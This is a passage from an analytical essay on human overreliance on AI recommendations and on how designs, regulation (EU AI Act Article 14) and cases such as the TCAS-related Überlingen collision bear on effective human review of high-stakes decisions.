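| What makes a case hard | The search is long | Several answers are plausible |
| What the explanation shows | The path to the proposed exit | The words that influenced the AI |
| Overreliance in easy cases | No clear change | Lower with explanations |
| Overreliance in hard cases | Lower with explanations | No reduction, possibly an increase |

The results are compatible because "hard" means something different in each experiment. A large maze takes effort to solve, but anyone can tell whether a line crosses a wall, so the highlighted path replaces a long search with a short check. A hard biography takes about as much effort to read as an easy one, but the reader may be torn between professor and psychologist. A highlight on the word "research" shows why the AI chose professor, but psychologists do research too, so the reader still has no firm answer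 to compare with the AI's.

Zhang and colleagues measured this second kind of difficulty by how much participants disagreed when they classified the biographies without AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular profession, the difficulty score is

1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The 14 biographies ranged from 0.1, where 92% of participants agreed, to 0.66, where about 47% did. Because the score is based on agreement, whether or not the answers are correct, a biography that nearly everyone gets wrong in the same way would count as easy.

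The easy cases differed too. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept only the small mazes that all six test solvers got right, so there was probably little overreliance for an explanation to reduce. In the biographies, the AI's suggestion drew people towards wrong answers even in easy cases. A reader who more or less knew the answer could see from the highlights that the AI had relied on the wrong words.

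The biography result is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The effect of explanations on agreement with wrong suggestions changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). At every level of difficulty, participants chose the AI's wrong answer more often than they did without AI, whether or not the AI explained its answer. At best, the explanations undid part of the harm from the wrong suggestions. The maze result is firmer because highlighted paths also reduced overreliance in a later study with 114 participants, but few professional decisions are as easy to check as a maze.

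A third experiment measured how difficult each person found the decisions. In *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024) gave 34 participants an image-recognition task and estimated their mental workload from the electrical activity of their brains, recorded with electroencephalography (EEG). They reported that participants relied on the AI less appropriately when decisions were difficult, and that explanations had no significant effect. The results hinted that explanations could help with easy decisions but not with difficult ones.

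This experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations, and its measure could only separate easy decisions from difficult ones. It does suggest that the problem with difficult decisions isn't limited to biographies, or to cases where difficulty is measured by disagreement.

Choosing where to divert a flight can be hard both because it takes a lot of calculation and because the best choice may be uncertain. Calculating the fuel on arrival at twenty airports takes effort, but a crew can check the calculation for one airport much faster. The crew may remain unsure whether a passenger having a heart attack is better off at the nearest airport or at one near a better hospital, however long they think about it. If the AI explained how it weighed distance against medical care, the crew would know its priorities, but not whether they were right for this passenger.

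### The effort of checking

The same information can be easy or hard to check, depending on its form. In another of their studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, left, up, right". Participants had to map each word onto the maze, and they overrelied on the AI more than those who saw the highlighted path. An exploratory comparison showed no difference between written directions and no explanation.

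In a later version, the rest of the AI's path turned blue once it crossed a wall, to make errors as obvious as possible. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This suggests that people will reject a recommendation when they can plainly see that it is wrong. The design is less useful as a model for a real aid, because an AI that could mark exactly where its answer fails should not recommend that answer.

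Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* notes that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take substantially less work to verify than the task takes to do manually.

### Stated confidence

An aid can also show its confidence in each recommendation, so that people know which ones to check. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the recommendations made with 90% confidence are right.

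Suppose an aid recommends airports for 100 diversions, 80 of them with 95% confidence and 20 with 60%. If its confidence is calibrated, four of the 80 recommendations and eight of the 20 are wrong. A crew that checks only the 20 less confident recommendations, and checks them well, will catch eight of the 12 errors by checking a fifth of the recommendations. If the aid reported 95% confidence every time, the same 12 errors would be spread among 100 recommendations that looked equally safe. Even with calibrated confidence, the crew would miss the other four errors, and the high confidence attached to those recommendations gives it a reason not to check them.

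Zhang writes that experiments have repeatedly found that showing a model's uncertainty helps people rely on it more appropriately. He adds that uncertainty is very hard to calibrate, because an AI can often be wrong with high confidence. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes two recent laboratory studies. In one, uncertainty cues reduced overreliance, and in the other, highlighting the model's confidence helped people catch errors. But it also cites research in which marking uncertainty on individual pieces of text often slowed people down and did not reliably help them rely on the model appropriately.

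Some designers have other AI models check a recommendation, so that the check doesn't depend on a model's view of its own answer. In the second trial of planted errors, three other language models produced the coloured ratings that helped physicians. However, the other models may miss the same errors as the model they are checking.

Calibration also holds only on average. An aid with no traffic data could still be right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, because traffic is rarely the deciding factor. When a major airport closes and many flights need somewhere to land, the aid may be wrong far more often, but its reported confidence will not change. The crew still has to notice that the case is unusual.

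### Answering before seeing the recommendation

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can use a recommendation. The aid may require them to give their own answer first, or it may delay showing the recommendation. People who answer first have an independent answer to compare with the recommendation, which several pilots in the simulator study wanted.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several cognitive forcing designs in 2021, with people assessing the nutritional content of meals. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs reduced reliance on wrong predictions but also on correct ones. Participants also did best with the designs they least liked and trusted.

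*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly concludes from several studies that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. If people reject five more wrong recommendations but also five more right ones, they have become more sceptical without getting better at telling the two apart. We would expect this if forcing adds effort but no knowledge. Waiting thirty seconds may not help someone who can't decide between professor and psychologist, but it is more useful to someone who knows the answer and hasn't stopped to think.

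*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a milder version, in which people saw part of an explanation and had to work out the rest. In one of its two experiments, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar mistakes with the help of suggested solutions. Across both experiments, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, at least for grammar, where a reader can check a complete reason for a correction against what they know of the language, and leaving out part of it makes the check harder.

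Cognitive forcing takes time, and users tend to dislike it. If a crew must choose an airport before it sees the recommendation, the aid can't speed up that first choice. It can only confirm the choice or prompt the crew to reconsider. That check may be worthwhile when the crew has a few minutes to spare, but making the crew choose first removes one of the main reasons for using a recommendation in an emergency, which is to save time.

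### Withholding doubtful recommendations

An aid can also withhold a recommendation that would probably do more harm than good. In the example of 100 diversions, suppose crews deciding alone would choose a suitable airport 80% of the time, both overall and in the 20 cases where the aid has low confidence. If they decide those 20 themselves and accept the aid's other 80 recommendations, they will choose a suitable airport 92 times, compared with 88 if they accept all 100.

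The gain depends on how well crews do without a recommendation. If the doubtful cases are also hard for people, and crews get only ten of the 20 right, the total falls to 86 and withholding the recommendations makes the result worse. The aid therefore has to estimate the person's chance of being right as well as its own.

Zhang describes several methods for deciding when an aid should offer help. Some systems model how likely a person is to decide a particular case correctly, while others use information such as what the person knows about a concept to learn when to help. Early results on simple tasks are promising, but these estimates can also be wrong, and it is unclear how well they would work for complex decisions. A person can't easily notice a bad estimate, because they only see that the aid has offered no help.

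A crew that knows the aid withholds doubtful answers also has good reason to trust the remaining answers more, and may check them less. In research on language models, *PaperTrail* reports that removing direct answers reduced overreliance, but often took more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

### Fluent reasons from language models

Language models give reasons as fluently as they give answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested how such reasons affect people who cannot check the answer. It compared reasoning traces (the intermediate steps a model writes out), summaries of those traces, and explanations generated after the answer.

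Reasoning traces and explanations generated after the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. The paper calls them "persuasive but not informative". There is also evidence that a reasoning trace need not accurately reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

This is a severe test because participants could only look for flaws in the explanation itself, such as a contradiction. The result doesn't show what happens when an expert can compare the reasons with a patient's chart. The participants were closer to someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also cites research in which people judged explanations by how plausible they sounded rather than by whether they were correct.

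*Justified or Just Convincing?* argues that researchers should measure whether a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which is different from measuring whether it helps them predict what the model will do. A user might learn from an explanation that the model always recommends the nearest airport and still not know whether the nearest airport is a good choice today. Some researchers already train models to write reasoning that people can check more easily.

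Sources give people something outside the model's text to check. *PaperTrail* reports an experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas verifiable sources reduced overreliance on incorrect answers and supported reliance on correct ones. But a link is useful as a check only if someone opens it. In a question-answering experiment described in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect the sources helped more through their credibility than their content. If so, a respectable link might also make a wrong answer more convincing.

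### Evidence next to the answer

Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach in their own experiment. They asked 208 crowdworkers to assess eight claims each from professional fact-checking websites. A language model predicted whether each claim was true and output its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents each prediction was based on without leaving the page, though the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

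All participants saw the prediction and the percentage. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, for example that the two documents disagreed. A third group saw no explanation. The researchers varied whether the model was right and how certain it was. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the prediction or do more research.

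Participants overwhelmingly rated the evidence as the most useful source of information, whether or not the model was right and whatever explanation they saw. Those given explanations used the evidence less, but turned to it when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. They found explanations particularly helpful when the model was correct or highly certain.

Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations and relied less on the evidence that could have exposed its errors. The study doesn't establish whether trust caused this difference. Ratings of usefulness also don't show how many errors the evidence helped people catch.

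An earlier version of the experiment asked participants to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. After three trial sessions, the researchers noticed that people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so they changed the question and added the time limit, which made sense for a study of reliance. This behavior suggests that when the evidence is two short documents, people can reach a verdict themselves about as easily as they can check the AI's. An AI would save them more work if it found the documents among thousands, but they would then depend on it not to miss an important one.

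### When no correct answer is available

Sometimes a recommendation has no correct answer to check it against, as when a company asks a language model which of two strategies to pursue. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes testing how well such a recommendation holds when the question changes. Its "reliance certificate" uses four tests, in the order below, and the first one that changes the recommendation determines the rating.

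| What the test does | Rating if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|
| Repeats the question | No warrant |
| Rewords it or reorders the options | No warrant |
| Makes the situation more specific | Conditional warrant |
| Moves to a broader or related situation | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that survives all four receives a rating of strong warrant.

Vardi and Sedoc checked the certificate on 40 questions that experts had sorted by how much support a recommendation should have. The average rating rose or stayed level from each category to the next in all six models tested, and a statistical test supported the expected order in five. On another 100 questions, higher ratings from all seven models examined went with greater agreement among people who answered independently, and the relationship was statistically significant for six. The ratings also contained information that the models'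 stated confidence did not.

However, people can agree on a bad choice, and a model can be consistently wrong. An aid that lacked traffic data would pass the first two tests because it would recommend Hanover no matter how often the crew asked or how they worded the question. These tests also evaluate the certificate, not whether people who see it make better decisions.

Adding details to the situation could reveal more. If a language model recommended Hanover but changed its answer when the prompt added that ten other flights were heading there, the recommendation would receive only a conditional rating. A crew that saw which detail had changed the answer would know to call air traffic control. But in Vardi and Sedoc's procedure, another language model writes the variations, so the test would reveal this problem only if that model included a variation about traffic.

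## How high stakes change the assessment

No check catches every wrong recommendation, so the value of an aid also depends on how much harm the remaining errors do. Most experiments count errors, but an aid can reduce the number of errors and still increase the total harm if those that remain are more serious.

### Fewer errors, more harm

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a person makes 1,000 decisions alone and gets 100 wrong, and each error causes one unit of harm. An AI would get 40 of the same decisions wrong. When the person sees its recommendations, they accept 32 of the 40 wrong ones and correct the other eight. They also reject about 19 of the 960 right ones and choose something worse. Errors fall from 100 to about 51.

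Let c be the loss from an AI error that becomes the final decision, while each of the person's own errors still counts as a loss of one unit.

| Cost of an AI error (c) | Harm, person alone | Harm, person with AI | Harm, AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 51 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 83 | 80 |
| 5 | 100 | 179 | 200 |

If each AI error that the person misses does five times as much harm as any other error, the aid nearly halves the number of errors but raises the total harm by 79%. The aid breaks even when 32c + 19 = 100, where c is the relative harm of a missed AI error, so c is about 2.5. If the person caught half of the AI's errors instead of a fifth, the break-even value would rise to about 4.

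High stakes alone do not change the comparison. If every error causes five units of harm, whoever makes it, the aid cuts total harm from 500 to about 255. The aid does more harm than good only if the AI errors that people accept are considerably worse than the errors they would have made themselves.

Accepted AI errors may be worse than people's own because they are discovered late. A crew that chose an airport itself, with some doubts, may keep watching the weather there and change its mind in time. If people correct 60% of their own errors before any harm is done, but none of the AI errors they have accepted, an accepted AI error does 2.5 times as much harm on average as one of their own, which is roughly the break-even point. AI errors may also occur mostly in unusual cases, such as an aircraft flying with its landing gear down, where there is less room for a mistake.

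Omissions are especially likely to stay hidden, because a physician reading an otherwise sensible plan sees nothing to object to. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested language models and medical AI tools on questions of the kind that primary care physicians send to specialists. Depending on the system, following its advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test.

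In other cases, the AI errors that people accept do no more harm than human errors, and sometimes less. The AI may err mostly when two options are almost equally good. A pharmacist or a second physician may catch its errors later, or the person might have made the same mistake without it. People also make severe errors, particularly when tired or rushed.

The true value of c is therefore an empirical question, and it can't be determined from experiments that report only accuracy. Writing in AI Frontiers, Morey, Rayo and Woods warn that frequent small benefits can come with rare catastrophes. But Wu and colleagues weighted errors by severity and found that physicians still scored better with AI than without it, so the more serious errors did not cancel out the gain, at least on the outpatient questions they tested.

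### Harm that cannot be undone

A weak check before a decision matters less if the decision can be reversed, because someone may still catch the error later. A physician can stop a drug that isn't working, but a surgeon can't restore an organ after removing it, so someone has to find the error before the operation.

If a decision takes effect immediately, people also have no time to correct their own mistakes, which removes one reason for a high c. Irreversibility counts against a finished answer mainly when people would otherwise have kept thinking for longer. For example, a crew that sets course for Hanover straight away may fly past other airports that it would have kept within reach while undecided.

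High stakes also make it harder to learn by trial and error. A hospital can try out a scheduling tool for a month and drop it if it works badly. If the hospital tried out a tool that recommends operations, some of the evidence that it works badly would come from patients who had the wrong operation.

### Too little feedback to learn from

Pilots may divert too rarely to learn when to distrust an aid's recommendations. If the aid is wrong in 4% of diversions, a pilot who diverts five times in twelve years has an 82% chance of never receiving a wrong recommendation. Most such pilots would therefore not learn from experience how to recognize one.

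An airline or a hospital can pool its cases, but it still needs many to measure how often rare errors occur. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, an organisation needs about 3,000 cases without a severe error. It also has to find out how each case ended. Some outcomes can't be known because the decision prevents them. If a judge jails a defendant on an algorithm's advice, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released.

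Many organisations may not be monitoring the models they use. In their review of prediction models in hospitals, Amusa and colleagues found that few papers described any ongoing monitoring. They also report an external check of a widely used sepsis model. The model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but detected only 7% of the cases in which sepsis was being undertreated. Any hospital using the model could have seen the alerts, but it would have had to search for the patients the model missed.

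### The same error in many places

Physicians at different hospitals make different mistakes, whereas copies of one AI system tend to make the same one. Suppose 100 hospitals each admit one patient with the same rare condition, which a physician without AI would miss 10% of the time. About ten patients would go undiagnosed, and more than 20 would be very unusual. Now suppose all the hospitals use the same AI, which recognises nine out of ten such conditions, and physicians accept 80% of its errors. Averaged over many conditions, only eight patients in 100 would go undiagnosed, but for a condition the AI doesn't recognise, the number would be 80.

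The average is still better, and 80 missed diagnoses at once are not necessarily worse than eight on each of ten occasions. They are worse if the errors always fall on the same kind of patient, or if they overload something that everyone shares, as flight diversions can. If every aircraft bound for Hamburg carried the same decision aid, it might send them all to Hanover. That recommendation would have suited one crew, but given to all of them it would congest Hanover and so become wrong.

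A change in circumstances can also affect every user of a system at once. One study that Amusa and colleagues reviewed found that a hospital's sepsis alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the model was temporarily switched off.

One advantage of a shared error is that a single correction can remove it everywhere. Hospitals that pool their results also have a better chance of finding the error than a physician who sees one such patient in a career. Finding it depends on someone collecting the results, and on users not already treating the AI's answer as the correct one.

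### Human review as a legal safeguard

Lawmakers often respond to these risks by requiring a person to oversee the system. The best-known example is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people who do this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

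- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system safely

A reviewer who has all these abilities can still miss a wrong recommendation. Reviewers can use the power to override an answer only if they suspect it is wrong, and knowing about automation bias doesn't tell them which answer to suspect. The physicians in Pakistan had just completed a course on evaluating AI critically, and the nursing students had the contrary evidence on the same screen. Morey, Rayo and Woods object that Article 14 calls for oversight without addressing how the AI shapes the overseer's decisions.

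The article sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer misses 80% of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 64%. If both reviewers are misled by the same similarities, the share they both miss will be closer to 80%.

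These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. For aviation, the regulation only obliges rule-makers to take the requirements into account when they write rules on AI safety components.

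Article 14 does not set the share of errors a reviewer must catch. A regulator could ask what share reviewers do catch, and an organisation could measure this by planting errors for them to find. Without that figure, a review may reassure the public more than it protects them. A review can still be worth having because the reviewer can stop a system that has obviously broken down, and someone affected by the decision has a person to appeal to.

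### The case for following the AI

If reviewers miss most of the AI's errors, no review may be better. In the invented example, the AI alone makes 40 errors. The person reviewing its recommendations corrects eight of them but wrongly changes 19 correct recommendations, which raises the total to 51. If all errors are equally serious, the review does more harm than good. On this view, anyone who cares about the patients or passengers should follow the more accurate decision maker or let it decide.

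*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% CI 0.07 to 0.39). Where the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54, and where people were better alone, it did better than people by 0.46.

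Two of the tasks came from the same research group and used the same design, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People recognised 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, human review works best on tasks that people already do well without AI.

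Those experiments predate today's language models. More recent comparisons in medicine are more favorable to combining physicians with AI, but they don't show that physicians add much to a good model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 physicians work through difficult written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first. The AI alone scored 87% in the main results (the abstract gives 90%), which was not significantly different from the assisted physicians' scores.

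Wu and colleagues compared 101 generalist physicians with more recent models. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. AI access improved the plans, but physicians with it still scored lower than many AI systems alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the model per case and often left out the model's appropriate recommendations. This underreliance would have led to worse care for patients.

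In the same study, adding all of the model's recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the model alone. Each included useful actions that the other lacked, so replacing the physicians with the model would have lost some of those actions. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap, because it counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, which penalises people who write briefly.

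Other results suggest that physicians follow good advice only some of the time. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice, and occasionally gave up a right one. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time alone and 70.0% after reviewing AI advice, with very few harmful changes. More than half of the cases were outside routine primary care, so the physicians had a lot to gain from advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews the wider literature and reports that clinicians with language models do better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. But the size of the benefit varies, and publication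 bias remains a substantial risk.

The argument for following the AI gets stronger as the AI improves. Suppose it made four errors in 1,000 decisions, and people still accepted 80% of those errors and rejected 2% of the correct recommendations. About 23 errors would remain, about 20 of them from people rejecting correct recommendations. An AI error would have to be about 25 times as harmful as a human one before people did better without the aid.

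I think this argument succeeds if its premise holds for the decision at hand, but showing that the AI is better on average may not establish that. The medical comparisons gave the AI and the physicians the same written cases, so none could have included a nurse who notices a dialysis catheter that isn't in the record. An AI that beats physicians on paper may also do so at the bedside, but someone would have to test it there.

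The average is also a poor measure of the worst errors. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that rare errors can be extremely harmful in fields such as radiology and bail, and that it may be worth including people even if the AI is more accurate, provided they reduce the number of such errors. They recommend measures that weight each kind of error by the harm it does. Higher stakes don't make a poor check more effective, so if people can't recognise the most harmful errors, the stakes are a reason to improve the check or not to use the AI for those decisions.

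Always following the AI and letting it decide also differ in who is responsible. A physician who must accept and sign off on every recommendation takes the blame for decisions someone else designed. If an organisation has good evidence that people should always follow a system, it would be more honest to make that the rule and take responsibility for it.

### Commands that crews must follow

Airline crews must immediately follow commands from a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, even against an air traffic controller's instructions, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. TCAS uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to work out whether one of them is getting dangerously close. It first warns the crew about the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a command to climb or descend, usually when the two aircraft are about 35 seconds or less from their closest point. When both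 aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. TCAS is conventional software rather than machine learning, but its commands are finished answers, and lives depend on them.

The rule was less clear on the night of 1 July 2002. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing were flying on crossing courses at the same altitude over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the controller repeated his own instruction and the crew continued to descend. The two aircraft collided near Überlingen, and all 71 people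 on board died.

German investigators found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the TCAS command. They also criticised the international rules on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory. Aviation authorities later stated explicitly that a TCAS command takes priority over a controller's instruction.

The accident is a serious problem for any general claim that people should review finished answers when the stakes are high. It less clearly shows that people should trust computers over their own judgement, because the Tupolev's crew rejected the machine's command without having worked out a better answer. They had received two finished answers, one from a person and one from a machine, and had no time to find out which was right.

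Several features of the task make obeying the system the better policy here. A thorough check would take longer than the crew has. The system measures nearly everything that matters, chiefly altitude and how fast the aircraft are closing. An unnecessary climb usually does little harm, while ignoring a correct command can kill everyone on board. The most unusual feature is that a command is safe only if the other crew can count on it being followed. Even if the Tupolev crew had good reason to prefer descending, doing so would have put their aircraft in the path of the Boeing, which was descending on command.

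TCAS can fail even when a crew follows its commands. The version in use in 2002 could fail to reverse its commands when one of the two crews did the opposite of what TCAS told them, and every aircraft with that version had this flaw. Engineers improved the reversal logic in a later version, so one correction could protect the whole fleet.

A diversion has almost none of the features that justify obeying TCAS. The crew usually has minutes, has to weigh several goals, and may know something the aid does not measure. If the crew rejects Hanover for Berlin, no other crew is relying on it to land in Hanover.

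## Supporting the steps before the decision

A crew that has to divert usually has a few minutes to think, so software can help them think instead of recommending an airport. Zhang and colleagues want this process-oriented support to ease the hardest steps in reaching a decision, so designers have to study the people who do the work to learn which steps those are.

The framework has four parts:

- help with the step that people find hardest
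- transparency about what the system has calculated
- control over the criteria and the display
- recommendations that come late or not at all

### The four parts in a diversion

Gathering information is the hardest step for pilots. At some airlines, crews fill in a table of possible airports by hand as part of FOR-DEC. One pilot in the simulator study pointed out that a crew can spend hours on this but may have fuel for only half an hour. An aid can fill in the table for them, and they can still compare the airports in their own way.

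The crew also needs to know what the figures in the table mean. Suppose the table shows that the aircraft would reach Berlin with 1,800 kilograms of fuel. The aircraft burns 40 kilograms a minute while circling, and the crew has to keep a final reserve of 30 minutes, or 1,200 kilograms. If the figure in the table includes this reserve, the crew can circle for 15 minutes before using any of it. If the reserve is additional, they can circle for 45 minutes. They would not learn which is the case from an explanation of why the system ranked Berlin third.

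Control means the crew can adapt the aid to the situation. Besides editing the criteria, pilots wanted to pin airports to the top of the table and search for airports it had left out. One suggested an empty column for anything the system doesn't cover. A crew that had thought of the traffic could write "full" next to Hanover and keep using the rest of the table, but the column wouldn't remind a crew that hadn't. Other pilots wanted the aid to suggest criteria they might have forgotten, which could help if its designers had thought of traffic.

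If the aid recommends an airport at all, Zhang and colleagues want the recommendation to confirm or challenge a choice the crew is already considering. Several pilots suggested setting their own criteria before seeing a recommendation. Others wanted the aid only to mark each airport as suitable or unsuitable. Cognitive forcing also delays the recommendation, but it leaves people without help in the meantime, whereas this aid gives the crew the table and the hints from the start.

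Zhang and colleagues drew up the framework after the simulator study, basing it partly on the pilots' suggestions. The study therefore tested some of the framework's elements, but not the framework as a whole.

### How much to interpret

Zhang and Reicherts distinguish between providing data, curating it and interpreting it. Listing wind speeds provides data, highlighting the strongest crosswinds curates it, and judging Berlin unsuitable interprets it. They think AI developers tend to favour interpretation, which most easily takes the decision away from the user.

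The pilots disagreed about how much the aid should do. One wanted it to consider only hard facts, such as wind and fuel, and leave the crew to weigh the company's wishes and their own familiarity with an airport. Another wanted it to judge when an emergency was serious enough for the crew to exceed a normal limit.

Hints can also bias people, as the red runway markings in the simulator did. Designers therefore need to test hints with planted errors, just as they would test recommendations.

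The right amount of interpretation also depends on the user. Experienced pilots mostly know which columns matter, so an aid that offers little interpretation suits them. Zhang and colleagues expect that less expert users may need more guidance, such as explanations that direct them to important information. This guidance makes the aid more useful to them, but they are also less able to notice when it directs them to the wrong information.

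### Where to look and what to test

In pathology, the hardest step can be finding a tiny tumour in an enormous image of tissue. Lindvall and Lundström (2021), in *Rapid Assisted Visual Search*, describe a tool that takes the pathologist to regions that might contain a tumour. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tool does not show whether the model classified a region as tumour or how confident the model was, so the pathologist still has to make the diagnosis.

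The designers set the tool to miss as few tumours as possible, even though it would then flag more healthy tissue. To see why, suppose that 100 of 1,000 images contain a tumour, and that the pathologist recognises every tumour in the regions the tool flags. If the tool misses the tumour in ten images, 910 images will look clear and about 1.1% of them will contain cancer. If it misses only one, the figure falls to about 0.1%. The pathologist has more healthy regions to check, but may need only a glance to dismiss each one.

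This design makes most of the tool's errors easy to notice and recover from. The remaining misses are dangerous, because a pathologist who finds nothing in the flagged regions has good reason to stop looking.

Six pathologists tried the tool. Lindvall and Lundström report that it saved time without lowering quality, and that the pathologists gradually came to trust it. Six people are too few to show whether pathologists using the tool would miss rare tumours more often. Lindvall also worked for Sectra, a medical technology company, according to Linköping University's account of the research.

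Physicians who suspect sepsis often have to decide before they know how the patient's condition will develop. In 2024 a research team studied an existing sepsis alert tool. As Zhang and colleagues describe the study, physicians wanted to know which laboratory tests to order and when, but the tool addressed only the final diagnosis. The team proposed a redesign that suggests tests likely to reduce the uncertainty.

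Suppose a patient has a 40% risk of sepsis. One test would raise the estimate to 80% or lower it to 10%, while another would move it only to 45% or 35%. The first test is much more likely to change what the physician does. If the tool suggests the first test and the physician orders it, the result adds evidence that a risk score computed from the existing record can't provide. A wrong suggestion could still waste time or divert attention from a more useful test.

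An aid can also support a search without choosing what the person looks at. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026), participants chose between two options by uncovering hidden facts one at a time. They could take notes and ask a language model to summarise them. After each summary, the assistant asked about their priorities or what they still needed to know, and they then continued searching or made a decision.

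In two experiments with 54 people each, participants made more accurate decisions, and were more confident in them, with the assistant than without it. The assistant helped most when it was hard to predict whether further searching would turn up anything useful. The model worked only from the participants' notes, so it had little opportunity to introduce false information, but it also couldn't supply facts the participants had missed. The task was artificial, and a physician's notes would be harder to summarise without losing something important.

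### Evidence for and against

Miller proposes evaluative AI, software that presents evidence for and against a person's options. It suits decisions in which several explanations or courses of action are plausible. Zhang and colleagues regard it as one kind of process-oriented support, for tasks such as diagnosis in which the main difficulty is generating and comparing hypotheses.

*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* criticises the original idea for not explaining how the system would keep in step with the person's reasoning. The 2025 paper proposes that people add their own hypotheses while the AI helps to extract evidence, find further hypotheses and score them. If E is the evidence so far and H is a hypothesis, the score is

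s(E, H), a number from 0 to 1

The score measures how well a hypothesis explains the evidence. Two diagnoses can both score highly, because the scores are not probabilities that have to add up to 1. The system should also show how much weight it gave each piece of evidence.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) arranges a medical decision in three layers. Symptoms such as a cough or a high fever count for or against possible diagnoses, which in turn count for or against treatments. A physician can dispute the weight of a symptom or add evidence and hypotheses.

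For the patient in Nevada, the nurse could have entered the dialysis catheter as evidence against giving fluids. The system could then have rated fluids lower while keeping the evidence for sepsis.

However, this proposal also lets the system rank the diagnoses. The ranking is meant to express the system's preferences, not a final decision, but a busy physician may not make that distinction. If physicians read only the top-ranked diagnosis, evaluative AI works as an end-to-end recommendation.

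Both papers propose designs, and there is less evidence on whether this kind of support improves decisions. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Ma and colleagues that compared three roles for an AI in a text classification task. The AI either recommended an answer, listed the features for and against each answer, or argued against the answer the participant preferred. Each role had advantages and disadvantages, and recommendations were not always the most effective. But a simple classification task involves little of the reasoning that evaluative AI is meant to support.

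Weighing evidence on both sides also takes effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that people may prefer a simple recommendation, but argues that the effort can be worthwhile when the stakes are medium or high, the decision maker is accountable and there is time to explore the options. A crew with twenty minutes might meet these conditions, but a crew with a fire on board would not have time.

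### Criticising the person's answer

Critiquing systems are an older approach in which the person proposes a solution first. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines them as programs that take a problem and the user's partial or final solution, then critique that solution.

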